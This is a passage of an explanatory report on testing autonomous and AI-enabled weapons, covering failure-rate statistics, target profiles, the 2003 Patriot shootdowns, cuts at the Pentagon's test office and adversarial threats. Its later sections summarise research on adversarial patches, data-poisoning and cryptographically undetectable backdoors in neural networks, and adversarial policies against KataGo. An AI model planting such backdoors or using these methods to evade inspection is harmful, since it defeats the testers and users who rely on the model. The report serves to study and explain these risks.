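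When *a* is 1, the number *b* works like extra hours of failure-free testing. If the analyst sets *b* to 9,000 because an earlier model ran for that many hours without failing, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure rises from 50 to 91 per cent. But nine tenths of the evidence then comes from the earlier model, and that evidence is relevant only if the two models fail in similar ways. If the new drone has a different camera, the 9,000 hours may be very weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

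A developer's past successes are limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the analyst began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system also succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, someone essentially has to believe that figure before the tests begin.

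An analyst might try to avoid the problem with a prior that favours no particular rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors of this kind can give conflicting advice. After 60 clean trials, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely gives an upper limit of 4.8 per cent, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 3.1. The paper also warns that basing decisions on upper limits, though cautious, can lead to worse choices. Suppose an army's old drone has a known false-attack rate of 3 per cent, and a new one has passed 60 trials. A buyer who looked only at the upper limit would keep the old drone. Under the equal-chances prior, though, the new drone's expected rate is 1.6 per cent, and it has an 84 per cent chance of being the better of the two. The full distribution is therefore a better guide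 for choosing between weapons. An upper limit is still appropriate for a promise to the people living under the flight path, because the true rate could be well above the average.

Expert judgement can also supply a prior, but small doubts then have a large effect on the result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a drone's false-attack rate is below one in 10,000, but has no idea how high the rate would be otherwise. If the claim is wrong, the worst case is a false attack on every use. The chance of a false attack on the next use could therefore be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about one in a hundred. Almost all of that comes from the engineer's 1 per cent of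 doubt, so tightening the claim to one in a million would hardly change the result.

### Simulation and the choice of trials

A simulator can run 30,000 missions overnight. If the simulated drone makes no false attacks, the rule of three gives a limit of one in 10,000, but only for simulated missions. A real mission can end in a false attack only if its simulation does too, or if the two outcomes differ. The real rate of false attacks is therefore at most the simulated rate plus the rate at which the outcomes differ.

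Engineers can measure how often the simulator disagrees with reality by flying real missions and recreating each one in the simulator. If the outcomes match on all 300 missions, the rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1 per cent, so the upper limit on the real drone's rate of false attacks is also about 1 per cent. But if the drone made no false attacks on those 300 missions, the live flights alone are enough to establish that limit. Showing that the simulator is wrong in at most one case in 10,000 takes as many live missions as testing the weapon directly to the same standard.

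Simulation adds more when engineers understand the physics and can compare the simulator's predictions with measurements instead of just counting successes. Suppose 300 real munitions all land within five metres of the simulator's predictions, and no simulated munition comes within 100 metres of the boundary. Only an error twenty times larger than any the engineers have seen would carry a munition across, and they may have good physical reasons to rule that out. Littlewood and Strigini note that such arguments depend on small changes having small effects, which engineers cannot assume of software. For example, a slight change in an image may switch a classifier from confidently labelling it a bus to confidently labelling it a tank. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* therefore favours data from actual conditions when the risks are high.

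Engineers can also choose their live trials more efficiently. Suppose they want to vary the light (day or night), the weather (dry or wet) and the terrain (open or wooded). There are eight combinations, but four flights are enough to cover every pair of conditions:

- day, dry, open
- day, wet, wooded
- night, dry, wooded
- night, wet, open

This is a simple designed experiment. It would reveal a fault that always appears on wet nights, since one flight includes both conditions, but it would miss a fault that appears only on wet nights in woodland. The reduction in flights grows with the number of conditions. For ten conditions with two settings each, six well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings, while covering every combination takes 1,024. Because the engineers chose these flights rather than sampling them from real use, they cannot simply apply the rule of three to the total.

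Engineers can sometimes test only the dangerous cases and then adjust for how rarely those cases occur. Suppose weather records show that strong glare affects 1 per cent of missions, and the engineers have good reason to think that the drone makes false attacks only in glare. If it passes 300 trials in glare, its false-attack rate there is at most 1 per cent, and its overall rate is at most 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000. Establishing that figure would otherwise take 30,000 trials. But if the drone also makes false attacks in fog, the figure is wrong, and more trials in glare would not reveal the error.

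A computer can also search for failures in a simulator, adjusting the scene after each run to bring the drone closer to a mistake. This is an excellent way to find faults, and engineers can check each one with a live trial. If the search finds none, they cannot turn that result into a failure rate unless they know how reliably the search finds failures that exist.

### Official guidance

The US Department of Defense has published guidance that draws on most of these methods. It distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a system as they build it, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025),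 which covers developmental testing, the department asks testers to look for emergent behaviour and check whether users trust a system to the right degree.

A guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends extensive simulation, adversarial testing and runtime assurance. It also recommends combining live tests with virtual ones, in which real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive ones, in which the people are simulated too. The results should help validate models, quantify risks and certify systems for particular tasks. Certifying one task at a time makes the statistics more manageable, because 300 trials of a single task provide more evidence about that task than 300 trials spread over ten tasks.

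The department acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the necessary tools are still emerging. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called for a common framework across the armed forces. In Britain, Ashmore (2014), of the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk where quantification was possible.

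An army can also cope with a short test series by fielding a weapon gradually. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes a proposal to approve a few capabilities at first and permit riskier unsupervised tasks later, much as hospitals do with trainee doctors. After 60 clean trials, an army that allowed only 20 uses could expect at most about one false attack, even at the highest rate the trials could not rule out. Supervised use can then supply further trials, but only if supervisors record each attack they prevent as a failure.

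### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued the Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to oversee testing independently of the people buying the weapons. In its 2024 annual report, DOT&E insisted that testers use live data to validate and update digital models. On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the AI rules took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink.

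Its authorised civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth described the lost functions as redundant or non-essential and expected to save $300 million a year. Some positions have since returned. The staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, lists 45 for January 2026. But the land warfare team, which had been cut from 19 positions to 4, had regained only one.

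GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well. For about two months, they had no access to a contractor's central store of test data. The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some. By February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Some staff feared that the armed services might use that route to avoid operational tests.

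The staff also believed that the cuts had made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops. GAO's findings concern the office's capacity and do not identify a defective weapon that it missed. Still, applying the statistical arguments above takes people with the time and expertise to notice that 300 trials took place on 30 mornings, or that only 15 of them were over villages. Programme managers trying to meet a schedule have little reason to look for such problems.

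Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website. In their letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore them, arguing that the law requires an unclassified version. Without published test results, nobody outside the government can tell whether a weapon with no recorded false attacks has been through 30,000 trials or 60.

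## Targets that are not fixed in advance

A drone that made no false attacks in 30,000 trials may still make them often in a place with more false targets than the test range had, or different ones. Richard Moyes, in the Article 36 paper on target profiles, traces this to what the user specifies. The user of an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb specifies a "where and when". Someone has concluded that the target will be at a certain place at a certain time, and the weapon needs no description of it. With a mine, a missile-defence system or a searching drone, the user specifies a "what", and the weapon strikes anything that produces sensor data matching a target profile within a given area and period.

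A shell can also hit the wrong thing if the intelligence is bad or the gun is faulty, but before firing it, people can study photographs of the aiming point or send a scout. With a searching weapon, they have no particular object to study. The weapon may find something to attack even if there is no real target in the area.

### What falls within a profile

A profile only approximates what its designers want to hit. Moyes's example is an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under anything pressing down with more than 150 kilograms, which includes tractors and buses as well as tanks. Some profiles fit much more closely, such as the recorded sound of a particular enemy ship.

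Suppose a weapon's profile is the heat pattern of vehicle engines in general, and a commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles. Moyes objects to testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. Those tests would measure how often the weapon recognises a tank, but not how often it attacks a bus. The commander needs both figures, and with a stricter profile the weapon would attack fewer buses but also miss more tanks.

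### The chance of a false attack

The two figures are not enough to calculate how likely a false attack is. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) shows what else is needed. In its simplest model, a munition with a single warhead flies once over an area containing one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and false targets scattered at random. Whenever the munition passes over an object, it attacks if its sensor classifies the object as a real target and flies on otherwise.

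In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the model uses these quantities:

- *A* is the area searched, which equals the width of the strip the sensor covers times the munition's speed times its flight time.
- α is the average number of false targets per unit of area.
- *N* = α*A* is the number of false targets expected in the whole area.
- *p* is the chance that the sensor recognises the real target when the munition passes over it.
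- *q* is the chance that the sensor mistakes a false target for a real one.
- *m* = *qN* is the average number of such mistakes the sensor would make if the munition flew over the whole area without attacking anything.

The probability of a false attack is then

*P* = 1 − *p*(1 − e^(−*m*))/*m* − (1 − *p*)e^(−*m*),

where e is the constant 2.718….

The formula calculates the probability of a false attack by subtracting from 1 the probabilities of the two outcomes that avoid one. In the first, the munition hits the real target, which requires it to reach the target with its warhead unspent and then recognise it. If false targets are scattered randomly, the probability of making no mistake over a fraction *s* of the area is e^(−*ms*). Averaging this over all possible positions of the real target gives (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*, and multiplying by *p*, the probability of recognising the real target,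 gives the probability of hitting it. In the second, the munition attacks nothing, which requires it to make no mistakes anywhere, with probability e^(−*m*), and to fail to recognise the real target, with probability 1 − *p*.

Suppose the vehicle-hunting drone carries one munition and searches its twenty square kilometres in a place with 1.25 false targets per square kilometre, so *N* is 25. In Kish and colleagues' example, the sensor recognises 56.3 per cent of real targets and mistakes about 1.3 per cent of false ones for real, which makes *m* about 0.32. The drone then has a 0.48 chance of hitting the real target, a 0.32 chance of attacking nothing and a 0.20 chance of making a false attack.

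The sensor rejects almost 99 false targets in every hundred, yet 29 per cent of the drone's attacks are false, because it meets so many more false targets than real ones. The same sensor gives very different results elsewhere:

| False targets expected | Real target present | Chance of a false attack | Chance of hitting the real target | Share of attacks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.52 | 17% |
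| 25 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.48 | 29% |
| 50 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.42 | 46% |
| 25 | No | 0.27 | 0 | 100% |

The chance of a false attack rises to 0.27 when there is no real target, because the drone cannot use up its munition on one. A drone with two munitions also has a 0.27 chance of at least one false attack when the real target is there, because it still has a munition left after attacking that target.

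Recognition software alone therefore cannot guarantee that at most one release in a thousand is against something other than a tank, because that rate depends on how many tanks and buses the drone meets. A target bound applies to a weapon in a particular place at a particular time. The manufacturer may be able to supply *p* and *q* for stated conditions, but only someone who knows the area on the day of use can supply *N*.

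### Tightening a target bound with place and time

Because *N* grows with the area, a containment bound can tighten a target bound. Halving the search area or the flight time halves the number of false targets the drone is likely to meet. Searching when the roads are emptier also reduces that number. If a night curfew cuts the expected number from 25 to 5, the chance of a false attack falls from 0.20 to about 0.04.

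Making the sensor stricter also helps, but at a steep price. Kish and colleagues assume that *p* and *q* are linked by

*q* = *p*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*p*),

where *c* measures the quality of the sensor. They set *c* to 100. When *c* is 1, *q* equals *p* and the sensor cannot tell real targets from false ones at all. If the only aim is to hit the real target, the best setting recognises 72.3 per cent of real targets, with a 0.535 chance of a hit and a 0.318 chance of a false attack. The example above is the best setting under a ceiling of 0.20 on false attacks, and the chance of a hit drops only to 0.483. But suppose an authority insisted on a ceiling of one in a thousand. With 25 false targets in the area, the sensor would have to be so strict that it recognised about 0.4 per cent of real targets, and the weapon would be useless. At the original setting, the drone could meet that ceiling only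 in places with about 0.11 false targets expected, roughly one for every nine such searches.

Shrinking the area may leave the real target outside it, so it matters how well the user knows the target's position. In another of their scenarios, a report gives that position with a known error, and the munition spirals outwards from the reported point. If it searches out to ten standard deviations of that error, it encounters about 393 false targets. It is then almost certain to attack something, and its chance of a false attack is 0.385. If it stops at two standard deviations with the same sensor setting, it encounters about 16 false targets, and the same formulas give a 0.25 chance of a false attack, which is still very high. The chance of a hit falls only from 0.615 to 0.57, because the target is seldom far from the reported point.

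The model also shows why an authority should ask whether *p* and *q* stay fixed during a flight. Kish and colleagues calculated how the sensor's setting should change over time to give the best chance of a hit. Without a ceiling on false attacks, the best setting becomes less and less selective, until near the end of the search the munition attacks any object it detects, a tactic they call "go for broke". In their simplest scenario, varying the setting improved the chance of a hit by at most 3.4 per cent. A tester who measured *q* early in the flight of such a weapon would badly underestimate its later value.

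### Where the model breaks down

Kish and colleagues write that planners can get every number in the model from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, meaning the list of its units and equipment. This is doubtful for α, because an order of battle doesn't list civilian vehicles such as school buses, and civilian traffic may change by the hour. Moyes similarly argues that people have to judge an area close enough to the time of the attack for their judgement to still be true.

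The value of *q* measured in tests may not apply elsewhere either, because it is an average over the false targets the testers used. If the buses in one town fool the sensor 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a false attack with 25 of them in the area is 0.76.

The model also assumes that false targets are scattered independently, so that finding one does not make another more likely nearby. Civilians cluster at markets, at border crossings and in columns of refugees. Suppose an area is empty on nine days out of ten and has 250 civilian vehicles on market day. The average is still 25, and the average chance of a false attack is only about 0.08, lower than in the original example. But on market day it is 0.81, and an attack on one vehicle in a crowd is likely to hurt people in the others. (Decoys break the same assumption, since an opponent decides where to put them.)

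A cruder bound still holds when false targets cluster. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the average number of mistakes, so the chance of a false attack is at most *m*, or 0.32 in the original example. This is true whether or not a real target is present and however the false targets are arranged, as long as the sensor's average error rate is the same in a crowd as elsewhere and the drone meets each object only once. But the 0.32 bound applies to the average over many days. For market day alone, *m* is about 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

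### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that identifies missiles and aircraft by their flight path and other characteristics. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and stray signals, where mistakes are much more likely.

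According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, signals from sources such as jamming equipment and airport radars gave Patriot false targets in the 1991 Gulf War. Batteries began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack in the area. Units later switched to manual mode, and engineers changed the software and put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars. No friendly aircraft was lost, and Hawley believes the Army came away from the war with far too much trust in the automatic mode.

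Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's two airmen. A person approved the launch, so the attack was not strictly autonomous, but the crew had little to go on except the software's classification.

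The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. The Army had based the missile profile on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The inquiry thought the profile should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. The second check was a radio signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because of a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have tried another, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

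The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had about one minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. These findings are compatible with the British ones, but they leave out the breadth of the profile, which would have endangered any aircraft with a broken transponder.

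After this, commanders put their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire without a further step. On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

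The official summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on two points. In it, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Two batteries and the command centre all made the same mistake, and each one's report made the others more confident. The summary does not explain how an aircraft could be mistaken for a much faster missile. Interference would explain this and, if it affected more than one radar, would also explain why several crews agreed. Agreement is weak evidence when the errors have a common cause, as with separately written programs that fail on the same inputs.

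US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that there were a huge number of chances for error. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, while Patriot had to engage only nine enemy missiles. Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If it did so two million times, two mistakes give an error rate of one in a million, far better than the sensor in Kish and colleagues' example. A large share of the attacks were still false because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. By the rule of three, it would take about three million trials without an error to demonstrate such a low error rate.

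According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators did not learn of it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors. Nobody tested that assumption, and it was a poor one because crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

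After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and Patriot fired no more missiles in the war. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Like the curfew, a corridor keeps false targets out of the area where the weapon may fire. Better training and software have not removed the problem. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

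### Facts a sensor cannot read

The Tornado did not look exactly like a missile, so a narrower profile could have excluded it. But no profile can distinguish a farmer's pickup truck from one of the same model carrying fighters. The sensor reports both trucks equally often, so *q* equals *p*.

Suppose the farmer's truck is the only false target in the area, and the drone, with one munition, is equally likely to reach either truck first. It attacks the farmer if it recognises his truck as matching the profile and has not already attacked the other. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*/2), which is 0.40 when *p* is 0.563. One identical truck is twice as dangerous as 25 ordinary false targets. A better sensor raises the chance of attacking the farmer, to 0.50 if it recognises every truck of that model.

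A commander can protect the farmer's truck by clearing all civilians from an area, but Moyes points out that this does not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Moyes also doubts that profiles can distinguish combatants from civilians by appearance or behaviour, because people move in and out of the combatant role and civilians may behave like combatants.

Some people propose giving the weapon a second profile, of things it must not attack, such as vehicles marked with a red cross. Moyes objects that the law presumes an object to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas this rule protects only those with a mark the sensor can detect. All sorts of vehicles serve as ambulances, and the markings may be dirty or out of view. These problems make the rule unreliable, but it is still worth including because, if nothing else changes, an extra reason to hold fire can only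 prevent attacks. Moyes also warns that commanders may use the weapon more widely because they trust it to spare civilians. If the extra profile prevents a third of the sensor's mistakes but the commander doubles the search area, the chance of a false attack rises from 0.20 to about 0.26, using the figures above. Moyes suggests that commanders should judge the expected harm as if the feature were not there.

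A more promising reply is the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would rule out a target profile of pickup trucks. The restriction has a military disadvantage, because an army could not use such a weapon against fighters in pickup trucks. It also does not change *q*, and the sensor may still mistake a bus for a tank.

An object can be military by nature and still not be a lawful or sensible target. The Tornado was a military aircraft, but it was on the same side as the battery. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks. Some armies build ambulances on the chassis of armoured personnel carriers. These ambulances have legal protection, but they have nearly the same shape and heat as a carrier full of troops.

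Moyes considers banning weapons whose target profiles match both civilian and military objects wherever the two are mixed, or requiring users to keep civilians out. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets a precedent for keeping civilians out, since it allows certain landmines only inside a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or similar barrier. In practice, fences decay and guards flee while the mines go on working. The cordon for a drone with two hours of fuel has to hold for only two hours, so a limit on duration makes this protection much more credible for a drone than for a mine.

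## Adversaries who choose the conditions

The error rates calculated so far are averages over conditions that nobody arranged to make the weapon fail. Some buses in ordinary traffic look a little like tanks by chance, but an enemy may create such a resemblance deliberately. Even an accurate test record can be almost worthless against an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes how a weapon behaves and changes tactics to defeat it.

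### From the average to the worst case

As before, *f*(*e*) is what the weapon does in conditions *e*, and *S* is the set of permitted behaviours. Under an average-case guarantee, *f*(*e*) falls outside *S* with probability at most ε when *e* comes from a particular distribution, such as ordinary traffic on an ordinary day. Under a worst-case guarantee, *f*(*e*) lies in *S* for every *e* in the operating conditions *E*. An opponent who can choose *e* will look for one that makes the weapon fail. Such conditions may be easy to arrange even when ε is small, because ε only limits how often they occur under the assumed distribution.

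Suppose a drone's classifier is wrong on one tested image in a thousand, and one of the images it gets wrong shows a bus with a ladder on its roof, seen from the south-east at noon. This view hardly ever occurs in ordinary traffic, but if an opponent can keep presenting it, the classifier is wrong every time. An opponent who controls a fraction *r* of what the drone encounters can raise the classifier's error rate to *r* + (1 − *r*)/1,000. When *r* is one in ten, that is about 10 per cent, a hundred times the tested rate.

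An opponent who has captured a drone can run its software on as many images as they like, so finding one that fools it may not take long. If one image in a thousand fools the software, 3,000 random images have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This is the rule of three in reverse, because the number of clean trials that would demonstrate a low error rate is also the number of attempts that would probably expose a failure. At one error in 10,000, an opponent can search for a failure with a computer and 30,000 pictures, whereas a tester needs years of live trials to demonstrate the error rate. The opponent must then build something that looks like the picture that fooled the software.

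Some of the guarantees described earlier already cover the worst case. The release routine drops at most four munitions whatever the recognition software requests. The proof that treats aircraft as players in a game holds whatever the intruder does, but only if the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. The operating conditions in a worst-case guarantee for a weapon must likewise state what the opponent can do.

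The opponent's goal also matters. Hiding a tank from the drone makes the drone less useful but doesn't break any bound. Getting the drone to attack a dummy or a bus breaks a target bound, and if people are nearby, it may also break an effect bound.

### Decoys and disguise

A decoy is a false target built to match the target profile, and disguise makes a real target look like something else. The law of war permits both as ruses, but it forbids soldiers from killing or capturing enemies by pretending to be civilians.

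A perfect decoy, like the farmer's pickup truck, produces the same sensor data as a real target. Suppose a drone with one munition recognises 56.3 per cent of tanks, and an opponent surrounds one tank with nine perfect copies. If the drone encounters the ten objects in random order, it will almost certainly attack one, and nine times out of ten the one it attacks will be a copy.

Decoys are common in the war in Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones made of foam or wood, with a reflector that makes them look like armed ones on radar. According to media reports, they make up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, whereas a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. On the ground, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes*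 (2026) reports cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons left in plain view near well-hidden real ones. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in trenches.

None of these reports measures how often decoys fool recognition software. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, calls their effect on such software a hypothesis and notes that a system trained on confirmed decoys may learn to identify them. The opponent can then change the decoys.

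The danger a decoy poses to civilians depends on where it is placed. An attack on a rubber tank in an empty field is a false attack, but it hurts nobody. Whoever places the decoy has a good chance of choosing where the munition lands, and putting it beside an apartment block could get many residents killed.

### False navigation signals

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals, and a stronger false signal can make it calculate the wrong position. In June 2012, at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys broadcast false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering on autopilot. The software calculated that the drone was rising and made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground.

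Such interference is now routine in war. Ukraine's air force regularly lists Russian drones that it did not shoot down but that vanished from radar or strayed off course, some into Belarus. It credits electronic warfare for many of these. The lists are weak evidence about false signals specifically, because they also include drones that got lost because of jamming or broke down.

An autonomous weapon's runtime monitor also relies on the weapon's reported position, so a false position undermines the containment bounds that are otherwise the easiest to enforce.

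### Patterns that mislead image recognition

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted, step by step, to disturb a recognition network. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches on real cars, filmed from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. They measured the score for a detector's confidence that it has found an object.

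In edited images, patterns on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the score by 85.5 per cent on average, compared with 72.6 per cent for patterns on the roof. On the real street, the roof patterns worked better, cutting the score by 66 to 80 per cent, while the ground patterns cut it by 57 per cent in one set of recordings and 25 per cent in another. In the car park, the roof patterns were less consistent, cutting the score by 25 to 79 per cent.

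The test favoured the attacker, who knew every detail of the detector, and it involved only three cars and an old detector. Some of the loss in accuracy came from covering the roof at all. In the edited images, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20 per cent, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6. Still, patterns printed on paper greatly impaired a detector looking down from the height at which a small drone might fly.

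These patterns were designed to hide vehicles so that the drone would miss targets. Woo and Lee did not try to make the detector mistake one kind of object for another, the error that would turn a bus into a false target.

### Tampering with training data

An opponent can also act before the weapon exists. Developers often start from public image collections, and an opponent could add pictures that carry a particular mark and a wrong label. If the network learns to associate the mark with the label, the opponent can later put the mark on a real object to make the network misclassify it. This hidden response is called a backdoor.

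In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this attack at the Dutch research organisation TNO, using 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They aimed to make the network label marked objects as military trucks, which could lead a weapon to attack a civilian car. With a fifth of the training pictures altered, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. With two fifths altered, it succeeded up to 52 per cent of the time, but the network's overall score on normal pictures fell from 94 to about 72 per cent, which testers would probably notice. The network was often just as likely to mislabel unmarked objects, so the wrong labels in the training data may have caused more of the errors than the mark did.

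Few opponents could alter two fifths of an army's training data unnoticed. Liezenga and colleagues also built a program to detect altered pictures, which would rate an altered military picture as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time. But they tested it on a small data set and one kind of attack, and an opponent who trains the network, or supplies it ready-made, has much better options.

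### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, considers an army that pays a dishonest contractor to train a network. The contractor wants the network to pass every inspection and still contain a backdoor.

One backdoor construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The contractor adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the network gives whatever answer the contractor wants. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor. Testers who can only submit inputs and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find a difference. A valid signature practically never turns up in random testing, so 30,000 clean trials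 would be no evidence against such a backdoor.

An inspector who could read the network's code might spot the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction, in which the contractor follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who sees all the weights and data may be unable to distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

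The results depend on several assumptions:

- Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any inspector to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.
- The contractor controls the training. An army that trains the network itself, with its own random numbers, removes this attacker.
- For the backdoor that survives full inspection, the network comes from a specific family of methods known as learning over random features. The theorem does not cover every modern image recogniser.
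- Somebody can deliver the trigger intact. This is easy with a digital file. Through a drone's camera it would be much harder, since noise alters the pixels and even a small error normally makes a signature invalid.

An opponent who can only corrupt labels is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted this way cannot be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. If training on the attacker's labelled examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the trigger by running the same training procedure.

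But the defender needs those examples, and an opponent saving a trigger for the first day of a war would not show it to anyone beforehand. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a network does not by itself supply them. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the training images to the trigger as well as corrupting the labels. It therefore matters a great deal who trained a weapon's network and where the data came from, and an authority can't determine either by testing the finished product.

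### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers have used the game of Go to test whether a sufficiently capable system still has exploitable weaknesses, and whether developers can find them first and train them away. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human.

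Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and its training used less than 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. When KataGo played without search (looking ahead), an early version of the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into ending them too soon. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and retrained the adversary.

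The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

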